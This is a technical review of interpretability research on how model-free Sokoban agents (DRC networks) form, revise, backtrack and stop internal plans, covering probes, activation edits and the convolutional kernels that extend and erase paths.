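# Backtracking and plan stopping in learned search: how neural agents revise or halt an internal plan, and how to measure it

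## Plans, search, backtracking and halting: the terms and the tests

Learned search is search-like computation that a neural network picks up in training, without a programmer writing a search procedure into it. A conventional chess engine, by contrast, runs code that programmers wrote to generate moves and compare the positions they lead to. Some networks that learn a puzzle by trial and error hold a sequence of future moves in their activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) before they make the first move. Researchers can read such a sequence while it forms, and they have seen some of these sequences change before the agent acted on them. These changes raise the questions of whether the network drops or repairs a plan because the route fails, and what makes it stop planning and act.

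The best-studied case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it and drew arrows on the board wherever the network's activations indicated a future push. In one level, the arrows at first followed a short, obvious route from a box to a target. That route could not work, and during the opening steps the arrows shifted to a longer one. Bush and colleagues describe the agent as evaluating the first route, concluding that it would not work and forming another.

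That description makes three claims, and each needs its own test. The first is that the network uses what the arrows represent; a reader might be able to extract it from the same numbers even if the network doesn't use it. The second is that the shift happened because the first route failed. The longer route may instead have simply taken more computation to assemble. The third is that the network returned to the point where the two routes split, which it must have done for the shift to count as backtracking.

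### What counts as a plan, and what counts as search

An older approach judges planning by behaviour alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the architecture used in most of the Sokoban work. They argued that an agent that plans should generalise across a vast number of situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time to think. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their behavioural measure need not exclude such a network. But behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent that replaced a bad plan from one whose plan was good from the start. That distinction requires definitions that refer to the network's internal state.

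Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as any sequence of future actions, including a memorised or bad one. A network causally represents a plan when two further conditions hold. Let zₜ be the network's internal state now, sₖ a possible later state of the puzzle, and m a simple model, such as a logistic regression. First, m must predict the later action aₖ from zₜ and sₖ with sufficient accuracy, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average. Second, when an experimenter alters zₜ so that m predicts a different plan, the agent's actions must change to match. The model m must be simple because a powerful enough one could solve the puzzle itself from an encoding of the board.

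Search requires more than having a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The evaluation may be crude, but the network must choose among competing plans. A network could therefore hold a causally represented plan, and even correct it, without searching in this sense, for example by improving a single plan.

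Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. If the agent avoids or improves bad plans, they take it as evidence of evaluation. The same shifted arrows can therefore satisfy one definition without showing whether the other is met. This largely explains why the two groups, working on closely related networks, worded their conclusions about search differently.

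### Four things that look alike

A small maze helps distinguish the remaining terms. The start S is one step from a junction J. One corridor runs from J through A to B, a dead end. Another runs from J through C to the exit G.

Revision, the broadest term, is any lasting change to an internal plan before the agent carries it out. If the plan S-J-A-B changes to S-J-C-G, the network has revised it, whatever the cause. A change that disappears on the next pass does not count as revision.

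Backtracking is a kind of revision in which a path fails and the network undoes it back to an earlier choice, then tries another path from there. In the maze, the network would remove B and then A, keep J, and add C. Replacing the whole plan at once with a complete new one would be revision without backtracking, as would switching from a working route to a shorter one.

An extension stop is the point where a represented path stops growing. A path that reaches B and stays there has stopped, and so has a path that reaches G, but neither has been undone. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes separate mechanisms for stopping and undoing in a Sokoban network. Negative contributions at walls and targets keep a path from extending further, while negative values that spread back along a path erase it.

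Halting is the end of internal computation, after which the network acts or answers. It differs from an extension stop, which is when a single path stops growing. The network may keep computing after every path on the board has stopped growing, and an agent may act on a half-built plan.

Accounts of maze routing sometimes use "backtracking" for the last stage of an algorithm, which reads a finished route from the target back to the start. Working backwards from a goal, usually called backward chaining in symbolic AI, is different from undoing a failure. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports backward chaining in a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. The model starts at the goal node and climbs one level of the tree with each layer. Since a node in a tree has only one parent,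 the climb never meets a fork and the model never has to undo a step. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a similar direction on graphs, based on a count of the operations by which a transformer merges partial paths. Neither result is evidence about whether a network abandons a path that fails.

### Depth-first, bidirectional and A* search

Depth-first search certainly backtracks, so comparing a network with it makes it easier to check a claim that the network backtracks. The algorithm keeps one current path and always tries to extend its end. Suppose that at J it takes the corridor to A first. The path grows from S to S-J, then S-J-A, then S-J-A-B. Neither B nor A has an unvisited neighbour, so the algorithm removes B, then A. C is still untried from J, so the algorithm adds C, then G, and halts. Counted in squares, the path has lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4. In a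 record of the plan over time, backtracking appears as the fall from four to two, which stops at the junction. The algorithm needs some record of visited squares, or it would enter A again. In a finite maze it finds a route whenever one exists, though not always the shortest.

Other algorithms can leave a similar trace. Breadth-first search reaches J after one step, A and C after two, and B and G after three. The branch through A ends at B, which is an extension stop, but the algorithm never undoes anything. Dead-end filling, another way to solve mazes, closes off B, then A, and takes the squares left open as the route. Squares disappear from the dead end back to the junction, as they do in depth-first search, but no path through them was ever a candidate. To claim backtracking, an observer must first see the failed path in place and then see it retreat.

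Bidirectional search grows paths forward from the start and backward from the goal, and halts when they meet. If each position offers *b* moves and the solution takes *d* of them, a one-way search may have to generate on the order of *b* to the power *d* positions, while each of two half-length searches needs only about *b* to the power *d*/2. The method requires a known goal and some way to work out which positions could precede a given one. In the small maze, the forward search reaches J and the backward search reaches C, which is next to J, so neither has to back out of the dead end at B. A bidirectional searcher may have nothing to undo where a depth-first searcher does, so a network that seldom backtracks might still be searching. This matters for Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues see a resemblance between the network's planning and a bidirectional search that extends many paths at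 once.

A* search keeps a list of partial paths and always extends the most promising. It ranks each by f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* finds a lowest-cost solution. It can leave a path long before reaching a dead end because another path now has a lower f, and it may return to the first path later. Its leading path therefore changes often, and many of these changes are revisions but not backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues used A* in 2024 to compute optimal solutions to Sokoban levels. Their h was the sum, over all boxes, of the distance in rows plus columns to the nearest target, which cannot overestimate because one push moves one box one square. A level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor. Such a solver gives the length of the best solution and the number of positions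 it expanded, and both can be compared with the time a network spends on the same level.

### Sokoban and the push that cannot be taken back

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by moving into it. If a wall or another box is directly behind that box, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The standard research levels, which Guez and colleagues released as Boxoban, have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area.

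Foresight matters in Sokoban because the player cannot pull boxes. A walker who meets a dead end in an ordinary maze loses only a little time, but a Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner that is not a target has lost the level. Other mistakes take longer to show. Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent has to reject that push while it is still only part of a plan, because it cannot undo the push afterwards. Walking is nearly always reversible, so an agent can walk about while its network computes further without damaging the position.

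The agent gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues set this step penalty at 0.01. Taufeeque and colleagues set it at 0.1, so ten wasted steps cancel the reward for placing a box. Applying results about delay from one setting to the other therefore requires some care.

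Boxoban levels come in unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Guez and colleagues made the harder sets by collecting levels that a trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts, so "hard" means hard for an earlier network of the same family, not necessarily for A*.

### The DRC network

The agent that recurs in this literature is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, and it uses learned gates to control what it keeps. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid, here with one position for each square of the board and 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. It updates the grid by convolution, applying the same small set of weights at every square to compute new values from that square and its immediate neighbours.

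A DRC(D, N) network stacks D such layers and runs the stack N times for every action. The standard version is DRC(3,3). If *i* is the encoded picture of the board and s₀ is the memory left over from the previous action, the network computes sₙ = f(*i*, sₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3 and chooses its move from the result. Each pass is called a tick. Three layers over three ticks give nine layers of sequential computation per action, and because the memory persists, a plan can keep developing over many actions. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Another connection pools each layer's output over the whole board and sends the summary to every square, so information about a distant obstacle doesn't have to spread one square at a time.

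This network is trained by model-free reinforcement learning. It plays Sokoban and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. It is given neither the game's rules nor a search procedure. It outputs a preference over moves and an estimate of future reward, and has no separate component for predicting the next board. MuZero, from the same laboratory as the DRC, instead learns an explicit model of its environment and runs a hand-written tree search over it.

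A DRC runs a fixed number of ticks per step, so it has no halting decision at the level of ticks. A DRC(3,3), for example, cannot run a fourth tick before a difficult move or skip the third before an easy one. On its own, the agent can get more computation only by taking a step that doesn't commit it to anything. Experimenters can also give it more by adding thinking steps, on which it sees the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. Five thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) fifteen extra ticks.

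Different groups trained their own networks of this design. The one that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2024 has 1.29 million parameters, receives the board as a colour image and was trained for about two billion steps. The 2025 study of its kernels uses the same network. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic encoding of the board. A mechanism found in one network is therefore only a good hypothesis about the other.

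### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that is trained to predict a chosen feature from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left, right or never. Their smallest probe uses only the 32 activations at that square and has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

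Plain accuracy would mislead here because most squares are never involved in a push, so a probe can do well by answering "never" almost everywhere. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each answer separately with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and then averaged over the answers. The control probe, which saw only the raw square, scored 0.96 on "never" and zero on "up". A probe on the network's second layer scored 0.91 on "up", which shows that the activations contained information about future pushes that a linear probe could read. Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan in the form "next action, action after that", but rejected the hypothesis that the agent plans in that format because probes on the activations beat the control only slightly.

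Probes are awkward for studying revision because they are trained to predict what the agent eventually does. If the network first holds one plan and later replaces it, an accurate reading of the first plan counts as an error. A score that rises from tick to tick may mean that the network is correcting wrong plans, or only that it is filling in blank ones. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe data because the plan is still forming then. That is sensible for training a probe, but those are also the steps on which one would most like to observe a plan changing. Measuring revision therefore requires, besides the average score, a record of which arrows were present on particular squares, which disappeared, and in what order.

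And a readable feature need not be a used one. Activations contain many by-products of computation, and a probe can find a pattern that merely accompanies whatever drives the agent. The remedy is an intervention, in which the experimenter edits the activations and watches what the agent does. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own direction vector for, say, "right" to the memory at a chosen square. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest edit that lifts the probe's reading to a chosen level α. For activations h and probe vector p, the new activations are

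h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Multiplying through by p confirms that the edit raises the reading to α if it was lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Bush and colleagues then counted how often the agent's move changed to match. Any edit can disturb a network, so they ran the same procedure with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

How accurately a probe reads a plan can differ greatly from how much the agent uses what the probe reads. In the 2024 experiments, a probe for the agent's own future movements reached an F1 of 72 out of 100, but edits along its direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 7 per cent of cases on average. The box probe reached an F1 of 86, and its edits succeeded in 49 per cent of cases. A low success rate does not prove that the information is irrelevant to the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square while the rest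 of the board still encoded the old plan, and they suggest that this contradiction may have caused some of the failures.

A successful edit shows that the plan steers the agent, but it doesn't explain why the network switched plans without an edit. To test for backtracking, an experimenter would have to remove whatever marks the dead end and see whether the plan still returns to the junction.

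## A Sokoban agent whose plan changes before it moves

After training, the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied solved 97.3 per cent of unseen unfiltered levels. At every square of the board, they looked for two pieces of information in its activations. "Box push direction", shown by the arrows in the opening example, is the direction in which a box is pushed off the square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction of the player's next step onto the square, or "never". The first describes leaving a square and the second entering one because the player pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. Single-square probes scored somewhat lower on the opposite pair, which describes the player leaving a square and a box arriving on it.

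An experimenter can assign these labels only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes to collect training data for the probes, then tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. For the player's movements, a probe on the third layer reached F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. The control probe scored zero on three directions and 0.23 on the fourth. For box pushes, a probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

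They also gave the probes a 3×3 patch of squares. On "push up", the control improved from zero to 0.40, but the second-layer probe improved only from 0.91 to 0.93. The network therefore keeps most of what it represents about a square's future at that square's own position in memory. This lets an experimenter studying revision watch one part of a route change while the rest stays the same, and edit the network's representation of a single square.

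The plan is spread across many activations and becomes visible when one draws the arrows for the whole board. These arrows tend to form chains from particular boxes to particular targets. The chains have flaws, such as a missing link or a wrong turn where the player walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the box arrows than in the player's, and they suspect that the agent works out the box routes first and then fits the walking around them. Later steps almost always repaired the mistakes. But some wrong arrows appeared in one layer while another layer already held a correct plan, so a bad route read from one layer may not have been the whole network's plan.

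### Short routes and contested targets

Bush and colleagues built levels by hand to make changes of plan easy to see. In five of them, the plan switches from a short route to a longer one. In four of the five, the short route requires a push the player cannot make. In one level, for instance, the arrows first show a box going up through a corridor, but the player cannot get beneath the box to push it. Over the next few steps, the arrows shift to a route around the corridor. In the fifth level, the player could push a box into the corridor, but it would then block the way to another box and its target. The arrows go down the corridor after the first tick and have moved to the longer route by the end of the second step.

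In these failures, the squares on the short route are mostly open, unlike the dead end in the small maze. The route fails because of where the player would have to stand or what the push would close off. A network that first links boxes to targets over open floor, and only later accounts for the player, would produce the same sequence of arrows. That would still be a correction, but a simpler one than simulating the whole route, detecting that it fails and backtracking.

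Another five levels show boxes switching targets. A target holds only one box, but the early arrows sometimes lead from two boxes to the same target. In one level, the upper-left and lower-left boxes both have routes to the leftmost target during the first three ticks. The upper box can reach no other target. On the fourth and fifth ticks, after the agent has already taken one step, the lower box's arrows turn towards a target at the top. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has learned that a box on a target keeps other boxes out. Competition between the two routes would also remove one of them, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the remaining route belongs to the box with no other target. Bush and colleagues show chosen examples and give no count, so it is unknown how often the network gives up the right route.

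Bush and colleagues designed the levels for clear pictures and chose which episodes to show. In each set of five levels, the pictures come from the first layer for one level, the second for two and the third for two. Bush and colleagues don't report how often, on ordinary levels, the agent's first plan contains a substantial route that later disappears, rather than a partial route that simply grows, and this limits all the examples of this kind. They also don't analyse the order in which the old arrows vanish, so the examples show that this agent revises its plans, but not whether it backtracks.

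### Walls that appear and vanish

Making a route fail on purpose is a better test of whether failure causes the change. Bush and colleagues let the agent take one step and then placed a wall across a route that its arrows already followed. In all five levels they show, the arrows formed a new route over the following steps. In one, the agent had planned to push the central box straight down to its target, and after the wall appeared the new arrows took the box left, down and then right. Walls never appear during an ordinary Sokoban level, so the agent had no training in this situation. Its memory still held the old route when the wall appeared, so the network had to replace a stored plan.

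They then did the reverse, removing a wall during the episode to open a shorter route. In three of the five levels the arrows moved to the new route, and in the other two they stayed on the old one. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network represents some routes as complete and stops looking for other routes for those boxes. The timing is loosely consistent with this. The agent missed one shortcut that opened after the second step and one that opened after the third, but took two that opened after the first step and one that opened after the second.

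Together, the two experiments suggest that a stored plan persists unless something breaks it, as one would expect if failure, and not just more computation, triggers revision. If the network instead worked out a fresh plan from the visible board at every step, it should find a new shortcut about as reliably as it gets round a new obstacle, but it finds shortcuts less reliably. Ten selected levels are weak evidence for this interpretation. A proper test would add walls to many ordinary levels, half of them across the planned route and half elsewhere, and compare how often the arrows move.

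One result counts against treating every vanished route as a rejected one. When Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with no player, it still planned routes from boxes to targets. On some of these boards, the routes faded many steps later until no plan remained, even though no wall had appeared and no route had failed. Bush and colleagues call this an unexplained curiosity.

### Fifteen more ticks

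The main quantitative evidence that the agent improves its plans comes from 1,000 episodes in which Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps before it could act. They applied the probes after each of the fifteen ticks and compared the arrows with what the agent eventually did. The average F1 rose over the ticks for both kinds of arrow in all three layers. The agent developed this ability early in training, around when extra time began to help it solve more levels.

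The F1 score can rise because the network adds missing arrows to its plan or because it replaces wrong ones. Suppose the route that the agent finally takes needs ten arrows. If the network starts with four correct arrows and leaves the other squares blank, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If it starts with a full route of ten arrows, six of them on squares that the box will never cross, F1 is 0.40. F1 reaches 1 by the last tick in both cases, but only in the second has the network rejected part of its earlier plan.

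The two histories do differ in precision, the share of displayed arrows that are correct. Precision stays at 1 in the first history and rises from 0.4 in the second as wrong arrows disappear. Bush and colleagues report their probes' overall precision but not its value at each tick, so readers cannot tell from the published curve whether the agent steadily extends its plan or rejects parts of it.

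A more revealing experiment used the levels described earlier, in which a tempting push seals off a corridor. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any extra thinking steps, but it needed two to reach that mark at length 10 and three at length 14. In the pictures from the longest corridors, the arrows at first lead the player straight into the near box. Meanwhile, a second chain of arrows grows backward from the box at the far end. When this chain reaches the entrance, the arrows beside the near box change to a plan that pushes that box out of the way.

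This experiment ties the change of plan to the arrival of the second chain. A longer corridor delays that arrival, and the agent needs correspondingly more time to avoid the mistake. If the network were only becoming more confident in a plan it already had, there would be no obvious reason for the delay to grow with the length of the corridor. Still, the network could change its plan this way without comparing the values of two complete plans, if paths grew at a steady rate and a local rule canceled a push into a square that the player needs to walk through.

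### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues built two more sets of 200 levels to test whether the arrows steer the agent. Each set contains 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the player can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the player can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route in both sets.

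In each edit, Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also add a direction vector to the square where the long route starts, until the player or the box has passed it. An edit counts as a success only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones.

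| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random probe | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors clearly have a larger effect than the random ones, and the decoded plan after an edit also shows the long route. But in the Agent-Shortcut levels the random vectors' success rates have standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors must have diverted the player quite often. The comparison is cleanest for box routes in the third layer, where the trained vectors succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the random ones 4.1 per cent. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the player's path than for the box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network finds walking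 paths largely by avoiding squares it has marked as unused, and plans box routes by some other means.

These edits show that the plan affects what the agent does. They are weaker evidence about revision, because the experimenter supplies the reason for leaving the short route and keeps supplying it. Bush and colleagues tested revision more directly on another 200 corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. At the corridor entrance, they added the vector for the player stepping inside, which the network would have represented itself if its backward chain had already reached that point. The edit doesn't specify what to do with the box, but when they made it in the second layer, the agent often solved the level, which requires first pushing the near box aside.

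Adding a vector for that sideways push instead worked no better in the second layer than adding a random vector. In the third layer, the box vector succeeded much more often than the player vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in the second layer, or between the second and third, and then updates the box routes in the third. The experiment controls at least part of what causes a revision, since adding one piece of a plan makes the agent give up a push that conflicts with it. But they measured success by whether the agent solved the level, so the result doesn't show how the old arrows disappeared.

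### When the experimenter lets go

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on their own network and criticised Bush and colleagues for relying on toy levels that mostly need little foresight. That criticism is fair for the interventions, but Bush and colleagues scored their probes on ordinary unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard set. Their box-directions probe reads the activations of all three layers at a square and predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. In one level, it first predicted that the fourth box would go down and to the right, and later predicted the different route that the agent took.

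Their edits with this probe succeeded in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall that it would later have to leave. If so, those edits failed because the moves were bad, which would be evidence that the network evaluates moves in some way. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added a best-case measure. For each situation, they tried all three directions other than the one the box was going to take, and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The success rate on this measure was 82.5 per cent.

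That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because three attempts are more likely to include a success than one, whatever causes the failures. If each edit succeeded independently 49.3 per cent of the time, at least one of three would succeed 87 per cent of the time. Showing that deadlocks explain the failures would require comparing the success rates of edits that lead to a deadlock with those of edits that don't.

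Taufeeque and colleagues' observation of what happens after an edit bears more directly on revision. When two plans were equally good, they could lock the agent into either. When they forced a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent in most cases formed a better plan and followed it. A system that checks and repairs its plans would behave roughly this way. But they give no rate for this recovery. Their single-square edits, which may explain some of their failures, may also have left the original plan in place for the agent to fall back on.

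The experiment by Bush and colleagues cannot show whether the agent recovers because arrows from the good route remain, since they kept the short route marked "never" for the whole episode. An experimenter could test this by overwriting the entire good route in every layer, waiting until the probe shows only the bad one, and then ending the intervention. If the agent still recovered, leftover arrows could not be the reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or compares their values when choosing a route.

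### Other agents, and a repeat by machines

Bush and colleagues also report, in less detail, evidence of planning in DRC networks with one and nine ticks per action, and in a ResNet, a deep network that has no recurrent memory and so cannot carry a plan from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a causally represented plan in a ResNet. Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues present preliminary probing results for a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

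Du and Chung (2026) later used the study to test whether AI agents could do similar research. Their paper, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describes Station, an environment in which language-model agents choose research questions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave these agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it forms internal plans, while withholding the original paper and web access. Before the runs, they divided the original paper's main findings into eleven criteria. The agents' final reports met 8.33 of them on average.

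One criterion is that the player evaluates and revises a plan when the current route is infeasible or inferior. It is one of four criteria about how plans form, and the reports met 63.9 per cent of these. Du and Chung give no separate figure for revision, but they say the agents failed to discover that the player plans from both ends, which is another of the four. If no report met that criterion, the reports must have met the one on revision in at least 55 per cent of gradings.

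This is weak support for the original finding. Chung co-wrote both papers, and Du and Chung acknowledge that the Sokoban study may have been in the language models' training data. They also report no new result about the Sokoban player. Their criterion accepts either an infeasible route or an inferior one, so a report could satisfy it by showing that the player switches to a shorter route when its first one would have worked.

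## How the Sokoban network drops a path that hits a wall

Arrows drawn from a probe can show that a route has disappeared, but not which weights removed it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for those weights in the DRC(3,3) trained for Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study. They worked out what individual channels represent, examined the convolutional weights that connect them, and edited both to test their interpretation. The revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), explains how a path starts, grows, stops and sometimes retreats.

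### Path channels

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them carry parts of the plan, and they call these path channels. A high value in a "box-right" channel marks a square from which the agent will push a box to the right. A route is a string of neighbouring squares, each with a high value in the channel for the direction in which the box leaves it. Some channels mark a planned push with negative values instead, but the mechanism is otherwise the same.

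Of the path channels, 20 each record box pushes in one direction, 10 record the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The player's channels copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the player must stand to push, and add the player's walk to the box. Eight other channels pick out the next move from this longer plan.

Some box and player channels are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering roughly steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. The long-term channel holds "down" while the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive. Once the agent has pushed the first box, that inhibition ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

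A disappearing arrow therefore does not always mean that the network has revised its plan. An observer watching only the short-term channels would see the arrow on that square turn from right to down, although the plan had not changed. The network also erases moves as the agent makes them. When the player or a box reaches a new square, the encoder, which processes the picture of the board, adds a value of the opposite sign there and deletes the completed move.

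To test whether the path channels hold the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped their accumulated memory. They ran the network on the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state, and put the resulting values into the chosen channels. Those channels kept whatever the network could compute in three ticks and lost what it had built up over earlier steps. On medium-difficulty levels, wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Most of the lasting plan must therefore be in the path channels. But the 10.5 per cent loss is not negligible, and 21 of the other channels have no clear interpretation, though some of these seem to matter on harder levels.

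Editing the channels directly also supports their labels. Over 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the 2024 box probe. Edits to the player's channels changed it in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the corresponding probe. All four figures use the best-case measure from the 2024 study, so the comparison with the probes is more informative than the absolute rates.

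### How a path starts and grows

The encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinear step between them, and the ConvLSTM's gates apply another convolution to the encoder's output. A chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply the weights together to get 9×9 filters that map the coloured picture directly to each gate. These filters show how the network begins a plan.

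For a box-right channel, such a filter activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, from which a box would reach the target by moving right. The network therefore starts path segments at both the box and the target, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from the arrows.

Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies at every square. In one row of the board, number the squares from left to right and let r(x) be the value of the box-right channel at square x. If the agent pushes a box right from x, the box lands on x+1, and by default the next push starts there. A forward kernel therefore passes activation from x to x+1. Working from the target, a box that must leave x to the right has to get to x first, and the simplest way is a push from x−1.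 A backward kernel passes activation from x to x−1. Leaving out the gates and all other channels, the next value at x includes

a · r(x−1) + b · r(x+1)

where a and b are the positive weights of the forward and backward kernels. The first term extends a path away from a box, and the second extends a path away from a target. Both terms act on every square, whichever end the path started from.

These kernels extend a path in a straight line. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down at the square where the box would change course. They have smaller weights than the straight-line kernels, so a path usually continues straight and turns mostly where straight extension has stopped. Both kinds of kernel encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model,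 a representation of how actions change the state.

A single convolution can move activation only one square. But each of the three layers has its own path channels, so a plan can advance several squares in one tick. On a 20×20 board, the plan has spread seven to ten squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

### How a path stops

With only the extension kernels, a path would run through walls and past its target. The encoder and channels that mark fixed features such as targets prevent this by adding negative contributions to the path channels at walls, at targets and on squares next to boxes.

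Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with a completed box-right path between a box and a target. The extension kernels add positive values one square past each end of the path. The encoder and the target channels add negative values on the same squares, which cancel the positive ones, so the path stops growing and the rest of it stays in place.

The expression above also shows how the network can erase a path rather than just stop it. A neighbour with value zero adds nothing to square x, but a negative neighbour subtracts from it. If the negative contribution at an obstacle only cancels the incoming activation, the path ends there. If it outweighs that activation, the end square becomes negative, and the kernels that would have extended the path pass the negative value along it instead.

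A detail of this network's gates makes the change of sign easy. At each square, a channel's output is

h = o · tanh(c)

where c is the stored value and o is the output gate. In a standard LSTM, o lies between 0 and 1 and can only shrink the stored value. In this network, o is itself a tanh and lies between −1 and 1, so a negative gate at a wall can reverse the sign of the output.

The path also depends very little on the stored value c. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced c with its average at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by 21.3 per cent. When they did the same to the output h, the network solved no levels. The plan persists mainly because the kernels feed h back into the next tick and rebuild it, so a negative value next to a path can take effect during the rebuilding.

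### Choosing one direction

A square may have high values in the channels for two directions at once, but the agent can follow only one. Among short-term box channels, the weights between different directions at the same square are mostly negative, and the weights from a direction to itself are positive. Each active direction therefore reinforces itself and suppresses the others until one remains, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so the network can store a later push without it competing with the next one.

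The experimenters tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared by the second tick, with similar strength at the box. The down channel reinforced itself slightly more than the right channel did, and four ticks later only the down route was active. When they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

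This mechanism can discard a valid route. In the test level, both routes worked, but a small asymmetry in the weights made the network drop one of them, so it revised its internal plan without backtracking.

### The backtrack level

The clearest example of backtracking comes from a 20×20 board that Taufeeque and colleagues call the backtrack level. The network extends paths forward from the box and backward from the target. The backward path goes up from the target to a junction, D1, where it can continue up or turn left. Because this path traces the box's route in reverse, upward growth appears in the box-down channel and leftward growth in the box-right channel.

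At D1, the straight kernel activates box-down much more strongly than the turn kernel activates box-right, so winner-takes-all inhibition favours box-down and the path continues upwards. At D2, the path hits a wall and switches to the box-right channel, then continues left across the board until it hits another wall at D3.

At D3 the output gate becomes strongly negative and outweighs the positive contributions. The negative value then spreads from D3 towards D2 and reduces the box-down activation of the path that had been dominant at D1. The alternative at D1 then becomes dominant and leads to a valid route.

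Forward kernels carry this signal back along a path that backward kernels built, because "forward" refers to the direction in which a box would travel, and the network built the path in the opposite direction, starting at the target. A box on the failed route would go from D3 to D2, then down through D1 to the target, and the signal travels in the same direction as it retreats from the dead end. In the box-right channel, the path grew to the left because each new square received activation from the square on its right, through the term b · r(x+1). During the retreat, each square receives the negative value from the square on its left, through the term a · r(x−1). If a path had started at the box and failed at its far end, the backward kernels would carry the signal back.

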